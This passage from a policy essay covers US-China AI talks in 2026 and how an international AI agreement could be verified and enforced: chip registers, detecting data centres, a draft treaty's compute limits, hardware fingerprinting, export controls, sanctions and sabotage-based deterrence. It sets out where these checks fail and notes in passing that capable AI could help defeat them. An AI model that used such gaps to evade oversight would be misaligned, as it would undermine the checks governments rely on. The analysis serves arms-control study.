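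If Paxton is right, a promise not to make biological weapons with AI would reassure China very little while the United States openly sought to dominate the technology. Amodei has argued for both such a promise and an American lead. The two positions are compatible if the purpose of the lead is to give a cautious country time to make AI safe, but Chinese leaders have no particular reason to believe that this is its purpose. The United States could make the promise more credible, without giving up any advantage in AI, by being more open about its biodefence work, although this could reveal weaknesses in American defences.

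### The dialogue of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced that the first exchange took place in September during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Roytburg reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

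Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries would hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

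The American account is nearly the same but uses Trump's name for the technology, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed on Trump's term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and neither mentions weapons or commits either country to limit anything.

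Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A rogue AI agent that breaks into a military network is an obvious case. A chatbot user who seems to be planning a biological attack might be another, but only if both governments regard this as a shared problem rather than an embarrassment. An agreed list of reportable incidents would partly serve the purpose of the fifth article of a weapons treaty, without requiring either country to restrict its developers.

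Tying the talks to trade may make progress harder. China's commerce ministry places the first exchange under the two countries' trade consultations, where officials also bargain over tariffs. Roytburg lists looser American controls on advanced chips among Xi's main requests for the summit. If China asks for chips in return for safeguards, critics in Washington will say that the United States is helping its rival catch up. Still, Wu quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more stable over the long term.

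### Trump's reasons for refusing

Trump's public remarks in the same week were much less encouraging. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

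On 26 September, the day both governments' accounts became public, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he also said the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways".

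These statements do not rule out every agreement. A hotline gives away no technology, and Trump's administration proposed and announced one. In Shenzhen in November, he and Xi also reached their loosely worded understanding on military decisions. He objects to rules that would slow American companies, as the MIRI draft would and Guterres's framework probably would. That objection would not apply to a joint promise against biological weapons unless someone proposed adding duties for developers.

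His argument about leadership is reasonable for commercial products, because a country that is ahead has more to lose from a shared limit on the pace of development than one that is behind. The argument works less well for terrorism, because attackers could use a Chinese model if Washington restricted only American ones. American superiority in AI would not remove this danger, although it might help scientists develop a vaccine faster. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to want safeguards on Chinese models, and it is unlikely to get them without offering the same for its own.

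American politics creates pressure both for and against an agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that heavy regulation would lose "the race to China". Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. The Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, whereas a president can issue a joint statement without its approval. This is another reason why a statement is more likely than a treaty, but it also means the next president could easily drop the statement.

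### What China and Russia say they want

China's official language is more cooperative. In May its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Xi said in September, standing beside Trump, that they had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. These statements do not commit China to any limit on its own companies, and they put development alongside safety.

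In July 2026 China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Many developing countries want access to AI more urgently than restrictions on it. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for shared regional pools of computing power as well as stronger institutions to manage risk. An agreement that only restricted AI would offer these countries little, and China could win their support by opposing it.

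China's record leaves more room for agreement on biological weapons. It has long supported adding a binding protocol with inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected such a protocol in 2001. A US-Chinese statement on AI and biological weapons would fit China's position. China would probably want the statement to bind governments and protect peaceful exchange, while American officials would worry more about open-weight models and terrorists. Both governments could sign a text that omitted each side's main concern, but it would add almost nothing to the convention.

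Lewis calls Russia's thinking on AI risk unclear. Its opposition to binding limits on military AI is clearer, but it has been more willing to support new international law against terrorism. In 2016 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed a convention against chemical terrorism, and Russia soon extended the proposal to biological terrorism. Western governments doubted that the convention would add much to existing law, including Security Council Resolution 1540, and it was not adopted.

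That proposal suggests where the three powers' interests overlap. Each wants to keep terrorists from getting biological and chemical weapons, and none wants foreigners to restrict its armed forces. They could agree to outlaw AI assistance to non-state groups, and to warn one another of suspected plots, without settling their disputes about military AI. Such an agreement would not address secret state programmes. It would also leave open whether publishing a capable model counts as assistance, and China and the United States would have to settle that before their companies could know what was banned. As of September, Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida after their talks in Shenzhen, which would give them an early chance to make at least a joint statement.

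## Could an agreement be verified and enforced?

Inspectors could probably detect the training of a very large AI model, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Weapons work would be much harder to detect, since many biological design tools take little computation to train and a finished model may run on a single machine. Enforcement would work better against companies and smaller countries than against the United States and China, whose participation matters most.

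### What inspectors could see

AI chips are easier to count than AI models, partly because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips and track them to their buyers. China's growing chip industry would need inspectors too.

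Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a leading recent Nvidia chip, into China. The range is so wide because the records are poor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still recommends tracking chips, because searching for hidden data centres looks difficult.

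The largest data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines and detect the waste heat. A government might disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to smelters and desalination plants. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

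People are another source of evidence. A secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might report it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments could not punish people who reported violations, contracts could not bar them from reporting, and other countries would offer them asylum. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most capable models.

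### The draft agreement, step by step

The draft, published in November 2025, aims to prevent superintelligence, but it is also one of the most detailed plans for checking any limit on AI. It would work as follows:

1. **Registration.** Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It places them in declared facilities and gives a new international agency a register of their locations, types, numbers and connections. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
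2. **Tracking.** Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the agency must approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
3. **Monitoring.** Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show what the chips are doing. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.
4. **Approval of training.** A developer that wants to use more than 10^22 operations submits its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Training above 10^24 operations is illegal unless the agency grants an exception, for example for medical technology. For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10^23.
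5. **Testing.** The agency can test newly trained models and tighten the limits if they turn out to be too capable.
6. **Challenge inspections.** If there is credible evidence of a violation, inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

The 120-day deadline is optimistic. Under the accompanying schedule, monitors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest.

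Challenge inspections have a more serious weakness, which is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each inspection needs the consent of every member of the agreement's executive council, which would at first consist of only those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto by giving both countries all the agency's information and expecting each to run its own intelligence effort.

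### What 16 chips can do

A limit on unregistered chips works only if a small cluster takes a long time to train a forbidden model. The time is:

*Training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)*

Suppose a small unregistered cluster has 16 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer uses 40 per cent of this capacity. The cluster then performs 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. It would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days, and the prohibition threshold of 10^24 in about five years.

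Scher and colleagues assume that developers use half the chips' capacity and a less precise form of arithmetic that runs about twice as fast. This makes their times shorter:

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | When monitors should have found the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
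| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the schedule, monitors have the least time to find the clusters that could exceed the limit fastest, but those clusters are also the easiest to find.

Better algorithms would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for four years, 16 chips that now need five years to train a model could train an equally capable one in about three weeks. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. This ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm.

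### Biological models below the limits

The draft's limits fit large general-purpose models much better than biological ones. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, took between 9 × 10^20 and 10^21 operations to train. That is at most a tenth of the monitoring threshold, and the 16 chips in the example could complete that training in less than two days.

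The largest biological models exceed the limits. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein model with 98 billion parameters that took more than 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb, six times the parameters times the amount of data, puts its training at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Both models would have needed an exception under the draft, and they might well have received one, because the draft encourages AI for drug discovery and other specific purposes.

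Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its estimates of training computation, available for only some of the models, range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of good data limits progress in this field more than a shortage of computation does. In a separate analysis, it found that the leading specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much computation as the leading protein language models.

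About one in five models in the larger survey adapts an existing model, most often a version of ESM-2. Adapting a model usually takes much less computation than training the original, so most such projects would stay below the draft's monitoring threshold.

Running a finished model can take even less hardware. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) reports that a smaller version of Evo 2 generated sequences of up to 256,000 letters on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. Analysing sequences of a million letters took 16 A100s, which together have about as much computing power as five H100s, so even this cluster would not have to be registered.

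Negotiators could set a lower computing limit for biological models, as President Biden's order did for reporting. But a single H100 at 40 per cent use could reach a limit of 10^21 operations in about a month. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to track individual chips in universities, which build most of the published biological models. Controls on the most sensitive biological data might achieve more, because the data is scarcer than the computing power.

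### Checking safeguards, training runs and secret laboratories

A promise that companies will keep safeguards on their models is fairly easy to test from outside. Inspectors can put dangerous questions to a public chatbot, and repeat the test without warning to see whether the company has relaxed its filters. They would still need inside access to check how well the company protects its models' weights from theft, or whether some customers get a version with fewer restrictions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines how governments could check that all frontier development follows a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

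National regulators could do most of the checking, and other countries would mainly need to know that the regulators were doing it properly. The bigger problem is that many biological tools have no safeguards to check. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of the other models in its survey. Where developers have published a model's weights, users can also remove its safeguards.

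The draft's system could give reasonable assurance that a ban on training large models was being followed, if the United States and China cooperated. Besides counting chips, inspectors could limit how fast the chips exchange data. With 2025 methods, training a large model needs much faster connections than running one, so a data centre with slow cables could answer users' questions but could not train a new model efficiently. A new training method could weaken this safeguard, and Scher and colleagues want the agency to keep developing better safeguards.

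A promise that a state's own laboratories will not use AI for weapons is by far the hardest to check. If an army laboratory downloaded a biological model and ran it on one computer, the chip register would show nothing unusual, and the laboratory would not be training anything that needed approval. Inspectors would have to enter the laboratory, see what the scientists asked the model and judge whether the purpose was hostile. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that creating a new AI system is much easier to detect than misusing an existing one.

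No inspectors check for biological weapons, and Lewis notes that remote verification is difficult without the country's consent. If a government is accused of using such a weapon, the UN Secretary-General can send investigators. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could help them distinguish an engineered outbreak from a natural one, which might identify a violation, but only after people had fallen ill.

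Before an attack, the best evidence of a violation might come from a scientist who defects, as Vladimir Pasechnik did from Biopreparat. An accused government would also need a fair chance to answer. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes that any concern raised with the help of AI come with an explanation and time for a written reply, and that formal consultations follow if questions remain.

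### What inspections would reveal

An inspector who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model may also learn how to build one. The draft would give the agency's staff all the code and training data for runs above 10^22 operations. They would have to examine the material under supervision and could not take away data or storage devices. These rules would prevent copying, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas. An American company would worry about Chinese inspectors learning its methods, and the Chinese government would worry about American inspectors for the same reason.

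Military computers are even more sensitive. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at such sites. This might persuade armed forces to accept the agreement, but it would also weaken checks where a government might most want to hide weapons work.

Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster and processes it in a way both sides can trust. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a much larger set of data. The code alone does not reveal the data, so inspectors could keep it while the owner kept the data secret. If the owner later changed the data, the code would no longer match.

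Inspectors could then choose some of the recorded tasks at random and have a secure computer repeat them. If the results did not match the record, the owner would have to explain. If inspectors repeat 1 per cent of all tasks and a forbidden training run takes up 300 tasks, the chance of picking at least one of those 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If a scientist asks an existing model for help with a weapon and this takes only one task, the chance is 1 per cent. Even if inspectors picked that task, an honest record would match, and they would have to look at the content to discover its purpose.

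*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that devices recording traffic between individual chips would be very hard to install, that devices further away capture less of the activity, and that owners may encrypt the data passing between chips. An additional check would confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds either the declared model or random data, leaving little room for a secret model.

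Chips could eventually contain their own monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms good enough to deter a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate. Until such mechanisms exist, they think inspectors need physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that very capable AI could help a violator defeat the checks, which is a reason to design the checks before such AI exists.

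### Criminal law and export controls

Domestic criminal law is the most practical way to enforce limits on companies, because managers have money, careers and freedom to lose, and prosecutors can compel witnesses to testify. The draft would require each government to set penalties severe enough to deter its own researchers and firms, but would leave the details to national law.

The main objection is that a government will not prosecute its own weapons scientists for following orders. Supporters can reply that criminal law can still deal with careless companies and private plots, which an agreement on AI misuse would also have to cover. A clear law might also encourage a government scientist to refuse an illegal order, though in a dictatorship this would take great courage.

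Export controls work on countries that refuse to cooperate. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to any country outside the agreement. A country that wanted a reliable supply would then have to join and accept monitoring.

Smugglers can get around such controls, and a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make its own. Lewis adds that controls by one country cannot replace an agreement. Defenders can answer that the controls only need to slow a violator down long enough for others to respond. That is plausible for a project that needs 100,000 chips, since smuggling in 1,000 would supply only 1 per cent of them, but not for a biological project that needs only one chip.

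### Sanctions and the Security Council

Sanctions can punish a government that export controls have failed to stop, and Iran's case gives some support for using them. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, and most ended after Iran accepted limits in a 2015 deal. But the United States left the deal in 2018, which gave other governments a reason to doubt that compliance would bring lasting relief.

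Sanctions did not stop North Korea, which went on to build more nuclear weapons after the Security Council imposed them in response to its first nuclear test in 2006. Sanctions can fail when rulers care more about a weapon than about their people's prosperity. They would also be hard to use against China or the United States, because so many other economies depend on trade with those two countries. Supporters of sanctions can reply that even unsuccessful ones make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and may discourage other countries from starting one.

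The Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country and authorise the use of force. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto action against itself or a friend. The Council can still act when all five see a common threat, as it did against North Korea in 2006 and against terrorists in Resolution 1540. It is therefore more likely to help against a small state or an armed group than against a great power.

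### Deterrence by sabotage

A 2025 proposal would rely on threats instead of courts or votes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. If a state tried, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and in the extreme case bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

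The draft agreement contains a similar threat. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware to stop another country from developing superintelligence. The member taking action would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate if it had followed the rules. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

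The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after the strikes, but China and the United States have them. A government whose data centre had just been blown up might retaliate before reading the attacker's published reasons. Defenders reply that the threat is meant to make an attack unnecessary, and that clear rules agreed in advance reduce the risk of misunderstanding. They also think states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's project even without an agreement.

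That reply is strongest for a huge data centre, where both sides can watch the project grow and warn each other long before it is finished. With biological weapons, the only target might be a laboratory whose purpose is unclear. The American attack on the Sudanese pharmaceutical factory in 1998 shows how badly a judgement about such a target can go wrong. Destroying the laboratory's computers also would not remove the model if copies existed elsewhere.

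The draft's other penalties would do little to restrain the United States and China, its two leading members. The executive council can call for sanctions or demand that a violator give up chips, but only by consensus, so either country could veto a ruling against itself. Either could also withdraw with 12 months' notice. A departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision, but one that wanted to build a forbidden system might refuse. The others would then have to choose between accepting the violation and threatening force.

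Scher and colleagues mention an alternative that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's registered chips. This would be less violent than an air strike, but each government would have to trust its main rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute. The switches would also have no effect on a biological model running on a single unregistered machine.
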